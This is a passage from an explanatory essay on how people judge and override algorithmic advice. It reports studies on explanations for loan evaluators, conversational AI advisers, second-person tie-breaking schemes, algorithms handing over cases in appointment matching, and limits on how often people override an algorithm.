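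An explanation may help more if people can check it against something they know. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators saw the main factors behind an algorithm's decision and others didn't. Those who saw the factors did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but their overrides were more selective and effective. They were better at spotting cases where the factors seemed to contradict one another.

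Being able to question an adviser may help in a similar way. In the first four rounds of one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who got no feedback switched to the AI's answer after a conversation 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. When the AI only stated its answer, the figures were 25% and 32%. Conversation made people much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they also switched to wrong answers more often. The comparison is imperfect because each adviser was either right in all four rounds or wrong in all four.

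### Thinking first or asking someone else

Another approach is to make people think before they accept advice. Participants in Jones and colleagues' study already did some of this. They all answered each question and rated their confidence before hearing from the adviser, and they gave a reason for their final answer. Many still accepted false claims. The study had no comparison group that skipped these steps, so we can't tell whether the steps helped.

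People who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire measuring this trait. This resistance is useful only if they resist false claims more than true ones, and the four-point difference doesn't show whether they do. Extra reflection also takes time and may make people stick with a wrong answer, as may judging before seeing a list.

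Berger and colleagues suggest asking a second person instead of asking one person to think twice. The first person and the AI judge the case separately. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, the second person, who has seen neither answer, decides. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 points and by 4.45 points overall.

When the second person had to settle a disagreement with the AI, they sided with it 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. This gives a d′ of 0.48, barely higher than the 0.43 for people who received advice. The main advantage of using a second person is that they have no earlier answer of their own to defend.

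The scheme needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. When there is disagreement in about a third of cases, it takes roughly seven extra judgements to get one more correct decision. This may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis, but probably not for a hotel review. The scheme also depends on people being reasonably good at the task. Four of the datasets had versions in which the AI explained its answers, and the scheme did worse than explained advice in three of the 16 comparisons. In all three, people were trying to spot fake hotel reviews, which they could do only 51% of the time on their own.

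### Letting the algorithm hand over cases

If the algorithm decides some cases and leaves the rest to a person, she never has to judge when to override it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 800 people who matched patients to appointments. The algorithm first made the matches with the highest confidence, and the person made the rest. Handing over 18 of the 20 matches worked best.

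With the best number, this system can't do worse on average than the person or the algorithm alone, because its options include handing over everything and handing over nothing. To find that number, the system has to try different ones and observe the outcomes, so some early cases get worse decisions.

The advantage in this experiment came partly from saving people effort, since they had two minutes for each set of patients and did slightly worse when they had to match all 20. The best number was 15 for people of middling ability, while the most able 40% did best with no help. By design, the participants had more accurate information than the algorithm, so a stronger algorithm should probably keep more of the cases.

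Evidence from other tasks is promising but limited. Only three of the more than 100 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis decided in advance which parts of a task the person and the AI would do. In these three, the person and the AI together did on average 0.22 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone, but this could easily be due to chance. The 2026 analysis found that some division of labour was associated with better results than people alone and than the better of the two, but the experiments that divided the work may also have used tasks that were easier to divide.

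An organisation can also limit how often people override the algorithm. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms might do this with managers who make many exceptions, though they warn that it could demoralise managers and waste what some of them know. A uniform limit for bail judges would also restrict the 10% whose overrides improve on the algorithm. Limits based on each person's record would be better, but setting them requires knowing which of that person's overrides were right.
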